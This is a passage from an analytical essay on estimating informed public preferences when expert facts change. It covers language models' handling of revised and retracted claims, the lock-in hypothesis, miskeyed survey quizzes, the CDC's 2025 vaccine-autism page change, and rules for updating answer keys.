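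Retraining the model on the change is another option, with its own risks. Huang and colleagues got their best results from exercises in which the model had to match several similar patients to a shared list of treatments, and so distinguish between close alternatives. These exercises raised its accuracy on a new set of cancer cases from 57.6% to 64.8%. They also tried two methods of knowledge editing, which change particular facts by directly altering a model's internal numbers. One raised accuracy on the cancer cases to 63.8% and the other had almost no effect, but both cut the model's score on realistic questions from clinicians by more than half. A modeller who edits one fact should therefore retest the model on facts that haven't changed.

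### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a dated notice that the paper is no longer reliable. The notice is a much clearer signal than a gradual change in expert opinion, so retractions are useful for testing whether models can connect a correction to the claim it corrects.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, which suggests that they relied on the supplied text and made little use of what they had learned in training.

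False alarms occurred in roughly one in a thousand answers or fewer. All three models correctly identified the same 14 of the 161 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected if they had guessed independently at the same success rates. Agreement among several language models is therefore not independent confirmation, as with economists who share a model.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study of 21 chatbots that had very different results for false alarms. The researchers tested the chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with a very large number of retractions, and by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The chatbots seem to have linked retraction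 with a name rather than with particular papers. A model could make the same mistake after expert consensus reverses, for example by treating everything experts say about fat as discredited.

Web access helps, but not reliably. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research didn't do this for any paper, and one of them, SciSpace, included the retracted paper without a warning in its overview of the topic in 8 of 15 cases. The tools also contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated each question, and one tool's answers switched between right and wrong about a quarter of the time.

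Users also have to ask a model whether a study has been retracted or questioned. Retraction Watch reports that Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess, 30 times each, the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that others had raised concerns about. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Someone who uses a model to estimate preferences will hardly ever ask it whether the studies behind its assumptions are still accepted.

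### When users and an AI learn from each other

The old claim can come from users as well as from training text or documents. If people learn a claim from an AI and repeat it in their chats, and the developer trains the next version on those chats, that version may treat the earlier version's output as new evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this would make a false belief permanent in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

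In their model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The people then tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust level λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A trust level of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and 0.1 reduces it to a tenth.

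Each side's confidence is then

AI's new confidence = its own evidence + (N − 1)·λ₁ × a person's last confidence

person's new confidence = their own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's last confidence

The error is that the AI's belief already contains what the person told it earlier. The person treats it as independent and so counts the same evidence twice. Substituting one line into the other shows that any confidence returns two rounds later multiplied by

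(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence from real measurements grows by only a fixed amount per round. The random errors of the first few rounds soon outweigh all later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the group settles on the true value.

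With N = 101 there are 100 people, and the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 0.01.

| AI's trust in each person (λ₁) | Each person's trust in the AI (λ₂) | 100·λ₁·λ₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Recycled confidence fades |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | The group reaches the truth but is too confident on the way |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | The group settles on a false value |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 | Recycled confidence fades |

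In the third row, old confidence quadruples every two rounds, growing about a thousandfold in ten, even though everyone discounts what they hear by 80%. The last row shows that people can trust the AI completely without harm if the AI gives each of them little enough weight.

Under the formula, whether an AI with millions of users locks in errors depends on how it combines their beliefs. If it averages them, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the product is λ₂. The group is then safe as long as people don't trust the AI more than its stated confidence warrants. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The danger comes from an AI that treats a million people repeating one claim as a million separate pieces of evidence, which is how the 5-micron cutoff came to look well supported.

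The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In one simulation, 100 AI agents discussed four opinions from an internet forum with an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents converged on a view near one end of the scale. This shows a loss of diversity, but it can't show that agents converge on false beliefs, because the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations.

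The researchers also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. An analysis of the most active users, which held more factors constant, found effects in the same direction on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

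Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Less variety in what people write about doesn't mean they hold more false beliefs. The mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking, conversations between people, and anything an AI can establish without its users, such as a proof that a computer can check. So the lock-in hypothesis describes a possible way for an old claim to survive a reversal, but nobody has yet shown a case of it. Modellers still have a reason not to count users' agreement with an AI as independent support for what the AI told them.

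### A test procedure

The studies suggest how a modeller could check a language model before using it to estimate informed preferences.

1. Choose several claims that experts revised on a known date, some well before the model's cutoff, some shortly before it and some after it. Add a few claims that haven't changed.
2. Ask the model about each claim without giving it any source. Ask what was accepted before the revision and what is accepted now.
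3. Repeat the questions with the old source, the new source and both together. Then add a sentence stating when the old claim stopped applying.
4. In separate conversations, under the same conditions, ask the model to predict what particular people would want. Write their profiles so that it is clear whose preferences depend on the claim.
5. Check whether the predicted preferences change along with the stated fact, and whether those that shouldn't change stay put.

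In 1980 experts accepted that cutting total fat protects the heart, a claim they now reject. Suppose a modeller describes 100 imaginary parents to a language model and asks whether each would want a limit on total fat in school meals. Sixty want a limit only if it prevents heart disease, 10 want one for other reasons, and 30 oppose any limit. The model should predict 70% support if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. After reading the new source, the model correctly says that the claim is false but predicts 25% support. Its prediction has moved 45 of the 60 points it should have, so the model has applied three-quarters of the change.

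The pattern of results shows where the problem lies.

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The stated fact is wrong without a source and right with the new one. | The change is missing or weak in the training text. | Always supply the current source. |
| The stated fact becomes wrong when the old source is present. | The model can't tell which source applies. | Remove old pages, or state when they stopped applying. |
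| The stated fact is right but the preferences don't move. | The model recognises the change without applying it. | Don't use its estimates on this topic. |
| Preferences move even for people whose reasons don't depend on the claim. | Something else is driving the predictions, such as the model's own default view. | Compare the predictions with the model's answer when it has no profile. |

The last problem is a real possibility, because the AI trustees in the 2025 experiment moved towards their models' default views on contested topics. The profiles of parents who oppose any rule are included to detect it.

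A few questions are not enough to test whether a model has taken in a changed fact. A model that fully applies 78% of changes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, has a 47% chance of passing three tests in a row (0.78³) and an 8% chance of passing ten. The modeller should also repeat and reword the questions, since some tools changed their answers when researchers asked the same thing twice.

None of these studies tested whether a model changes its account of what a person would want when a fact is reversed, so the case for checking this is an inference from their results. Zeng and colleagues tested whether medical advice changed with the guidelines, and the experiment with trustees tested votes but did not change any facts. The simulated Korean deliberation came closest but didn't involve a reversal. If models often fail to apply a new fact to a medical recommendation when given the source, they may well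 fail to apply it to what a person would want, which takes at least one more step.

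## Calculating informed preferences when a fact may be wrong

A modeller has to decide how to treat a claim that is probably true but not certain, even if the language model accounts for every changed fact. Suppose a government is considering a tax on a food, mainly because it is thought to cause heart disease. Of every 100 people, 30 support the tax regardless, perhaps because they want the revenue, and 20 oppose it regardless. The other 50 would support it if they were sure that the food causes heart disease, and oppose it if they were sure that it doesn't.

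Suppose the best available credence in the claim is 0.9. Estimated informed support is 80% if the answer key fixes the claim as true and 30% if the key fixes it as false.

### Averaging the cases or stating the odds

The modeller could average the two results, weighting each by its probability:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

This figure is the support the modeller should expect, on average, once everyone knows the truth. Actual support will be different: 80% if the food causes heart disease and 30% if it doesn't. The figure may interest a government that wonders whether the tax will stay popular, but it doesn't show how many people would want the tax now.

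The alternative is to ask what people would choose if they knew the odds. Suppose 25 of the 50 would back the tax at a credence of 0.4 or more, and the other 25 only at 0.95 or more. At 0.9, the first 25 join the 30 unconditional supporters, so informed support is 55%.

| Credence that the food causes heart disease | Average of the two cases | Choice at the stated odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
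| 0.9 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.35 | 47.5% | 30% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |

At 0.35, averaging suggests an almost evenly divided public, but 70% would oppose the tax if they knew the odds.

The choice a person makes at the stated odds is closer to an informed preference because nobody can yet know whether the claim is true, only what the evidence is and how strong it is. Someone who wants near certainty before the government taxes food opposes the tax if she knows that the credence is 0.9, but averaging counts her as nine-tenths of a supporter.

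In general, if p is the credence and F(p) is the share of the 50 who would act at p or less, then

average of the cases = 30 + 50p

choice at the stated odds = 30 + 50·F(p)

The two methods agree at every credence only if F(p) = p, meaning that people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There is no reason to expect that. Both methods put the majority on the same side in this example, but they could put it on opposite sides. If 35 of the 50 had a threshold of 0.95, support at the stated odds would be 45%, while the average would still be 75%.

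Averaging also misses options that are sensible only when the facts are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If 100 patients knew which drug was the cure, all of them would choose it. With even odds, averaging their choices across the two possibilities gives 50% for B, 50% for C and nothing for A, though nearly everyone who knew only the odds would choose A.

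Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend a rival principle. They consider choices, such as whether to recommend mammograms, in which one policy has a slightly higher expected value for each person but a much worse outcome for those who end up worst off. A policymaker with full information would know who those people were and might well choose to protect them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that a policymaker without that information should make the same choice. This is plausible when a fully informed person would choose the same option however the facts turned out. With full information, the 50 people who are undecided about the food tax would want the tax in one case and no tax in the other, so they can't use the principle to decide what to want.

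### Attitudes to risk and to trial policies

To estimate choices at the stated odds, a modeller needs to know people's thresholds, which ordinary surveys don't ask about. In the simplest account, a person compares the benefit B of the tax if the claim is true with the cost C of a pointless tax if it is false. They support the tax when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

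A threshold of 0.4 means that a pointless tax would do about two-thirds as much harm as a useful one would do good, and a threshold of 0.95 means that it would do 19 times as much. Probably few people think a food tax could do that much harm. Someone with such a high threshold more likely believes that a government should be almost certain before it taxes what people eat, and the estimate should reflect that value.

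Thresholds also depend on whether the government can undo the policy. Suppose people expect a permanent tax to last 40 years, and the government offers a two-year trial instead. If the claim is false, people lose a twentieth as much under the trial, so C falls from 19 times B to 0.95 times B and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.49. At a credence of 0.9, all 50 would accept the trial. If the 30 unconditional supporters accept it too, support is 80%, compared with 55% for the permanent tax. If people were certain that the claim was true, or certain that it was false, nobody would need a trial, so an average of those two cases would give it no support as a first choice.

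The calculation assumes that better evidence will arrive within two years and that the government will act on it. The tax itself won't provide that evidence, because heart disease takes much longer than two years to develop. A trial of the tax therefore makes sense mainly when a study's results are due soon.

A pollster can measure thresholds by splitting a sample at random and giving each group different odds. One group reads "Suppose there is a 9 in 10 chance that this food causes heart disease", and another reads "a 1 in 3 chance". With 500 people per group, each result has a margin of error of about 4 points. The questions say "suppose" because people may not believe odds presented as fact. Sapienza and Zingales found that telling Americans what economists thought didn't change their minds.

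Some people will also find the odds hard to interpret. The pollster can test for this by asking the same people about the tax at two different odds. Anyone who supports it at 1 in 3 but rejects it at 9 in 10 has probably misunderstood the question.

### When a quiz item has the wrong answer

In the regression method, a wrong fact causes a different error. People count as informed if they score well on the quiz, and the model shifts its estimates of everyone's views towards theirs. If the answer key is wrong, the model shifts those estimates towards the views of people who believe something false.

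Suppose the quiz has one item, "This food causes heart disease". The answer key marks it as true, but later research shows it is false. Of 1,000 respondents, 600 believe the claim and 400 don't. Support for the tax is 80% among believers and 30% among the rest, so reported support is 60%. The model counts the believers as informed and estimates informed support at 80%, so a modeller would report that ignorance had lowered support by 20 points. With the correct key, the estimate would be 30%, which means that ignorance had raised support by 30 points.

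Lengthening the quiz to, say, ten items may reduce the error from one wrongly keyed item, depending on who believes the false claim. The table below gives the estimated information effect when the true effect is −30 points. The estimates come from a straight-line model with no demographic variables, with 60% of respondents giving the keyed answer to each item and a correlation of 0.3 between any two correctly keyed items.

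| Items in the quiz | Believers do no better on the other items | Believers do better on the other items | Only a perfect score counts as informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 5 | +12 | +20 | +20 |
| 10 | +6 | +20 | +20 |
| 20 | +3 | +20 | +20 |

The error shrinks if belief in the claim is unrelated to general knowledge, because the score mostly reflects the other items, but it doesn't shrink at all if believers also do better on the rest of the quiz (here, with the same correlation of 0.3). Such a correlation is likely after a reversal in expert consensus, since people who follow the news closely will have learned what experts used to say. Dropping the item doesn't help much either. Even with only the nine remaining items, all correctly keyed, the model would still estimate an effect of +16 points, because high scorers tend to hold the false belief.

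Dilution also shrinks the estimate when the answer key is right. In the ten-item quiz, if the key were right and belief were unrelated to the other items, the model's estimate would be −7 points instead of −30. A long general quiz limits the error from one wrong fact because the estimate barely depends on that fact, which fits Gilens' finding that general knowledge scores don't capture the effect of specific facts.

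The last column describes a method that political scientists use. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, estimated the Brexit vote again from the same British survey, this time counting as fully informed only the 26% of respondents who had answered all six true-or-false items correctly. If the answer key were wrong on one item, all of these respondents would be excluded. For example, the last item states that there are about 100 Members of Parliament, roughly a sixth of the true number. If the modellers had keyed it as true, only people who got this item wrong and the other five right would have counted as fully informed. Modellers are unlikely to miskey a matter of record, but they could easily miskey a causal claim, such as one about food and heart disease.

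### Why the usual checks miss it

Test designers have ways of finding items marked with the wrong answer key. Normally, people who do well on the rest of a test get each item right more often than people who do badly. If the pattern is reversed, the key may be wrong. Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, simulated ten runs of a computerised exam, each with 1,200 candidates and eight wrong keys. Using three statistics together, they caught 68 of the 80 wrong keys without flagging any sound items. The hardest of the eight miskeyed items accounted for seven of the 12 misses.

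These checks find clerical errors in the answer key. In the simulation, able candidates usually knew the right answer, so their answers conflicted with the key and the item stood out. But when experts are mistaken, able candidates tend to give the same wrong answer as the key, and the item looks sound.

The usual scoring method can even give such an item extra weight. In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, Ahlstrom-Vij advises against simply adding up correct answers. He prefers item response theory, which estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates people who know more from people who know less. This helps if belief in the false claim is unrelated to general knowledge, because the item then gets little weight. But if well-informed people share the error, the item separates them well from everyone else and gets more weight. According to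 *Item discrimination*, an item can separate high scorers from low scorers too well because it also measures something else that is correlated with ability, and weighting items by how well they separate people can make the bias worse. In a quiz about contested health advice, that something else could be trust in officials.

Ahlstrom-Vij's guide also includes checks on whether all the items measure a single trait and whether scores rise with age and education, as political knowledge usually does. These checks are useful, but a quiz whose answer key reflects outdated expert opinion could pass them all, because only evidence from outside the survey can show that the key is wrong.

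### Several uncertain claims

Real policies depend on more than one claim. Suppose the case for the food tax involves five:

1. The food causes heart disease.
2. The tax makes people eat less of it.
3. People don't switch to something just as harmful.
4. The tax takes a larger share of income from poor households.
5. The tax costs farm workers their jobs.

Each of the five claims may be true or false, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Ten claims would give 1,024. A modeller rarely needs to study every combination, partly because some claims are true or false together. If claims 2 and 3 both depend on one study of an earlier tax, and a flaw in that study would undermine both, the modeller can treat them as both true or both false, which leaves 16 combinations.

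Treating such claims as independent can change the result. Suppose the 50 undecided people would support the tax only if claims 1, 2 and 3 are all true, and that the credences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.32. This is below the threshold of every undecided person, so support is 30%. If claims 2 and 3 are either both true or both false, the chance is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and support is 55%. Whether the tax has a majority therefore depends on whether claims 2 and 3 rest on one study or two.

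Next, the modeller can change one claim at a time to see which ones move support across 50%. Suppose that 4 of the 55 supporters would change sides if claim 4 were more likely than not, and a different 4 would if claim 5 were. Either claim alone reduces support to 51%, which is still a majority, but together they reduce it to 47%. The modeller should therefore test pairs as well, which takes only ten more calculations for five claims. Claims that never change the majority, alone or in pairs, can usually keep a rough credence, and the modeller can focus research on the rest.

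Sometimes people agree on a policy only because they disagree about the facts. One supporter of the food tax might want people to eat less of the food and believe that the tax will achieve this. Another might want revenue for schools and believe that people will go on eating as much as before. Whichever answer the key gives for claim 2, one of them loses their reason to support the tax. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, call this a "merely superficial consensus". They propose ways of aggregating people's beliefs that keep every plausible combination of them. The nearest equivalent for a modeller is to run the estimate under every plausible answer key and check whether the agreement holds under any of them.

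### Several answer keys

When people disagree about how to build a statistical model, Ahlstrom-Vij suggests running all the reasonable versions and averaging their results. For his three models of the Brexit vote, the average information effect is 4.7 points. He would rather leave out the version with authoritarian attitudes, but he accepts that the average can include it because a reasonable person might prefer it.

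A modeller can apply the same idea to answer keys by including every key that a qualified person could defend, even one the modeller thinks is wrong. But averaging the results makes less sense for keys than for Ahlstrom-Vij's models. Those models differ partly over what makes someone the same person once they are informed, a question that may have no single correct answer. But the food either causes heart disease or it doesn't, so at least one of the two fixed keys is wrong.

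Averages also hide whether the results agree. All three Brexit models put Remain above 50%, so averaging them hid little. The two fixed keys for the food tax give 80% and 30%, and their average of 55% looks like a narrow but reliable majority. (It equals the result at the stated odds only by coincidence.) It is better to publish the separate results and note which assumptions change the majority.

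The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of key, so the modeller should vary both. When Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reanalysed the British survey, they estimated informed support for Remain at 57.8% with one model and 58.7% with another. The information effect was about 10 points, about twice the 5.1 points from Ahlstrom-Vij's main model in the earlier study. Three models and two keys give six results, which can be reported in one table.

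Estimates from language models have more settings to vary, including the wording of the prompt. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had three families of models replay choices between pairs of policy options made by 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil. The political divisions among the simulated people depended heavily on how the prompt asked for their choices. If rewording the prompt moves support for the food tax by 15 points, a 5-point difference between two answer keys means little.

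A good accuracy score also doesn't show that a model is safe to use. Some online forums ask thousands of participants to vote on one another's proposals and use a model to predict the votes they didn't cast. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, found that models with similar accuracy on individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of support. The predicted votes can change which proposals rank highest.

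### Experts still supply the credences

Using a credence doesn't remove the dependence on experts, because the credence comes from them too. If they all share a mistake, their credence will reflect it. Many macroeconomists in 2006 might have given a credence above 0.95 that spreading credit risk had made banks safer.

But the estimate doesn't require an exact credence from experts. In the example with a single claim, informed support is 55% at any credence from 0.4 up to 0.95, so the result is the same whether experts say 0.5 or 0.9. The modeller can also publish the credence at which the majority changes, here 0.4, so that readers who distrust the experts can compare it with their own, which a fixed key doesn't allow.

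Taking credences from the public instead would cause other problems. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a 1979 proof by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser about rules that form society's beliefs only from people's beliefs and its values only from people's values, then choose the best option by those beliefs and values. Unless such a rule lets one person dictate the beliefs, it will sometimes choose an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

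Estimates of informed preferences avoid this dilemma by taking beliefs from the answer key. The drawback is that an estimate can contradict what everyone says they want. If all 100 people wanted the food tax, 70 of them only because of a false belief, informed support would still be 30%. People who use these estimates accept this deliberately, but it is a reason to be open about where the key's credences come from.

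### Officials could pick the result they like

A report that gives results for ten scenarios also makes it easier for a minister to quote the convenient one after seeing them all. Reporting a single figure doesn't prevent selective reporting, because whoever chose the answer key has already picked the result, and readers don't see that choice.

The modeller can limit this by choosing the main estimate and the list of scenarios before the survey, and by publishing all the results together. A minister who wants to rely on a different scenario then has to say which claim they disagree with and why. Someone could still influence which claims go on the list, so it would help to invite opponents of the policy to add claims before the survey begins.

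### A sample report

A short report on the food tax might look like this. All the details are invented.

> As of 5 December 2026, reported support for a tax on this food is 60%, and the main estimate of informed support is 55%. The main estimate comes from a survey of 2,000 adults, split into four groups that each read different odds. Three wordings of the question gave results from 53% to 57%. Before the survey, the modellers chose all the scenarios and decided which estimate would be the main one.

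| Claim | Credence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The food causes heart disease. | 0.9 | Median of 40 specialists, November 2026; half of them answered between 0.7 and 0.93 |
| 2. The tax makes people eat less of it. | 0.6 | One study of an earlier tax |
| 3. People don't switch to something just as harmful. | 0.6 | The same study, so claims 2 and 3 stand or fall together |
| 4. The tax takes a larger share of income from poor households. | 0.3 | Household spending data |
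| 5. The tax costs farm workers their jobs. | 0.2 | Two industry forecasts |

| Assumption | Informed support |
|---|---|
| All claims at the stated odds (main estimate) | 55% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 certainly true | 80% |
| Claim 1 certainly false | 30% |
| Claims 2 and 3 independent of each other | 30% |
| Claim 4 or claim 5 more likely than not | 51% |
| Claims 4 and 5 both more likely than not | 47% |
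| Two-year trial instead of a permanent tax, at the stated odds | 80% |

> The majority for a permanent tax disappears if the credence in claim 1 falls below 0.67, or if claims 2 and 3 turn out to be independent.

The figure rises from 0.4 to 0.67 because claims 2 and 3 must now also be true, and 0.67 × 0.6 is about 0.4. A second study of how people respond to such a tax would be the most useful next step. More research on heart disease could matter less, since even certainty about claim 1 would raise the combined chance only from 0.54 to 0.6 and leave support at 55%.

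## Deciding when a fact has changed and who may change it

At best, the credences in the food tax report were right on the day it came out. Whoever maintains an answer key has to decide when to change an entry, and can make two opposite mistakes. They can keep a claim after the evidence has turned against it, as American officials did with total fat. They can also drop a sound claim because an authority or a campaign has changed its statement without new evidence. Strict rules for changing entries make the first mistake more likely, and loose rules the second.

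### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC stated on its autism and vaccines page that studies had shown no link between the two. On 19 November, it changed the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, arguing that research has not ruled out a link with vaccines given to infants.

FactCheck.org examines the agency's reasons in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. The agency argued that no studies show that seven vaccines given in the first year of life don't cause autism. It described the evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as merely observational, and said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Rudy (2025) reports in *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* that the agency also said officials had spread the old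 statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

Some of this is true. Researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately, and the MMR studies are observational because withholding a vaccine known to work would be unethical. But a study can only limit how large an effect could be. It can't show that the effect is exactly zero. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those who had the MMR vaccine developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so an increase of more than about 2% doesn't fit its data. Under the CDC's new standard, no claim that something is harmless could ever count as evidence-based. Anders Hviid, who co-wrote the Danish study, called the change "a reversal of the burden of proof".

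The agency also cited two unfavourable results from the supplement to another study by Hviid, which covered 1.2 million children and found no link between autism and the aluminium in vaccines. The researchers had made more than 540 secondary comparisons. Even if aluminium had no effect, about 5% of these, or 27, would look statistically significant by chance, in one direction or the other.

Medical bodies rejected the new wording at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. A group of autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). Former and current CDC officials told reporters that career staff had played no part in the change.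 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, later confirmed that he had ordered it himself, according to ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the agency in August, told reporters that Kennedy was moving to "decision-based evidence making" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", its footnote and the footnote's replacement all came out of negotiations over appointments. The heading stayed on the page with an asterisk, and the footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator whose vote Kennedy had needed for his confirmation. In July 2026 the agency replaced the footnote with a sentence stating that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". It left the rest of the page alone, as Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism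 Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports. Cassidy took the edit as a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, but he still called the page wrong.

The same page also cites a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys. The publisher retracted that study in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found "fundamental methodological flaws", but the citation was still there after the July edit (NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*).

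On 10 August President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer vaccines for children and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research programme had by then run for more than a year and missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link.

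### How much an announcement should count

An official announcement can be evidence, because officials may know things that a modeller doesn't. How much it should count depends on whether they would have made it anyway:

new odds = old odds × P(announcement if the claim is true) / P(announcement if the claim is false)

A modeller might start with a credence of 0.01, which is generous, that infant vaccines cause autism. If career scientists reviewing new data would announce doubts about the existing consensus half the time when the claim is true, but only 1% of the time when it is false, their announcement multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the credence to about 0.34. If a politician would order the same announcement whatever the data showed, it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the credence stays at 0.01.

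The formula also applies to the old statement. If earlier officials would have denied a link regardless of the evidence, as the agency now implies, their denial was never evidence either. But the case against a link doesn't depend on their word, since researchers in several countries found no link in their own data.

### Five rules for updating

A modeller could **follow official bodies**. This takes little work, anyone can check it, and nobody can accuse the modeller of choosing convenient facts. But a key that followed WHO would have wrongly marked "COVID-19 is airborne" as false in March 2020 and kept it that way for about a year. Official bodies also disagree. *Lessons From Italy's and Sweden's Policies in Fighting COVID-19* describes two governments that adopted very different policies, each with scientific support. Politicians can also replace the officials. The previous CDC director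 lost her job after 29 days, following a clash with Kennedy over COVID-19 vaccines (CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*).

Surveys of experts are harder for a politician to control, and they show how much experts disagree. But a 2006 survey of macroeconomists would probably have found wide agreement that spreading credit risk had made banks safer. Including people who studied bankers' pay might have found more doubt, so who is asked matters more than how many reply.

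**Systematic reviews** summarise the evidence itself, usually with an interval. The 2009 review that found no effect of total fat on coronary deaths came out six years before the federal guidelines stopped stressing total fat. However, many questions that matter to voters have no recent review, and a review can rely on a bad study. The CDC supports its use of the retracted hepatitis B study by citing a 2014 government review that had judged the study reliable.

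**Forecasts and prediction markets** produce a credence directly, can change daily and reward people for being right. On the origin of COVID-19, Good Judgment's forecasters came close to the average in the expert survey. That is a sensible result, but we may never learn the answer and so may never be able to score the forecasters on it. A market also needs somebody to decide which outcome occurred. If a market on vaccines and autism had paid out according to the CDC's website, its price in October 2025 would have reflected what traders expected Kennedy to do with the website rather than the evidence on vaccines.

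The last option is to **let the model weigh the evidence**. A language model can read more studies than any committee and can redo its review whenever a new one appears. A model that counted documents would have repeated the error in the 5-micron cutoff, while one that calculated how fast a droplet falls would have caught it. Current models often rely on outdated pages and have trouble working out when a fact changed. If the same model also predicts what people want, its default opinions can enter the estimate of informed preferences twice, through the facts it chooses and through its predictions.

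The rules would have treated the CDC's change differently.

| Rule | Entry for "vaccines do not cause autism" after 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Follow the CDC | Changes from true to open |
| Follow surveys of experts | Stays true |
| Follow systematic reviews | Stays true |
| Follow forecasts | Stays true, unless the question pays out on the CDC's wording |
| Let the model decide | Depends on whether the model trusts the CDC's page more than the studies |

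Systematic reviews seem the best default where a recent one exists, and expert surveys where none does. A changed official statement, a sudden move in a forecast or a model's objection is more useful as a reason for the modeller to recheck an entry than as grounds for changing it.

American doctors have had to make the same choice. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for information, and that some now write their own.

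### What developers and the US government require

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should hold back its opinion mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. Under these rules, Claude could tell a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, whatever is on the CDC's website.

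In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and focus on accuracy and reliability. On topics with several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly and reflect how much support each has. This works well once a model knows which questions are factual and which are contested, but a government agency can make a factual question look contested by changing a web page.

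A July 2025 executive order set out the US government's Unbiased AI Principles, which cover language models that federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

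The principles don't specify who decides whether reliable information is contradictory, though few people would object to the truth-seeking principle as worded. If a federal employee asks a model whether vaccines cause autism, a plain "no" fits the studies, but an official who counts the CDC's page as reliable could complain that the model had hidden an uncertainty. An agency can end a contract over a breach, so a developer has some commercial reason to have its model give the answer the buyer prefers.

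All three texts concern how a model should answer, but none gives a procedure for deciding whether a particular fact has changed. A modeller who builds on one of these systems has to supply that procedure.

### Expert monopolies

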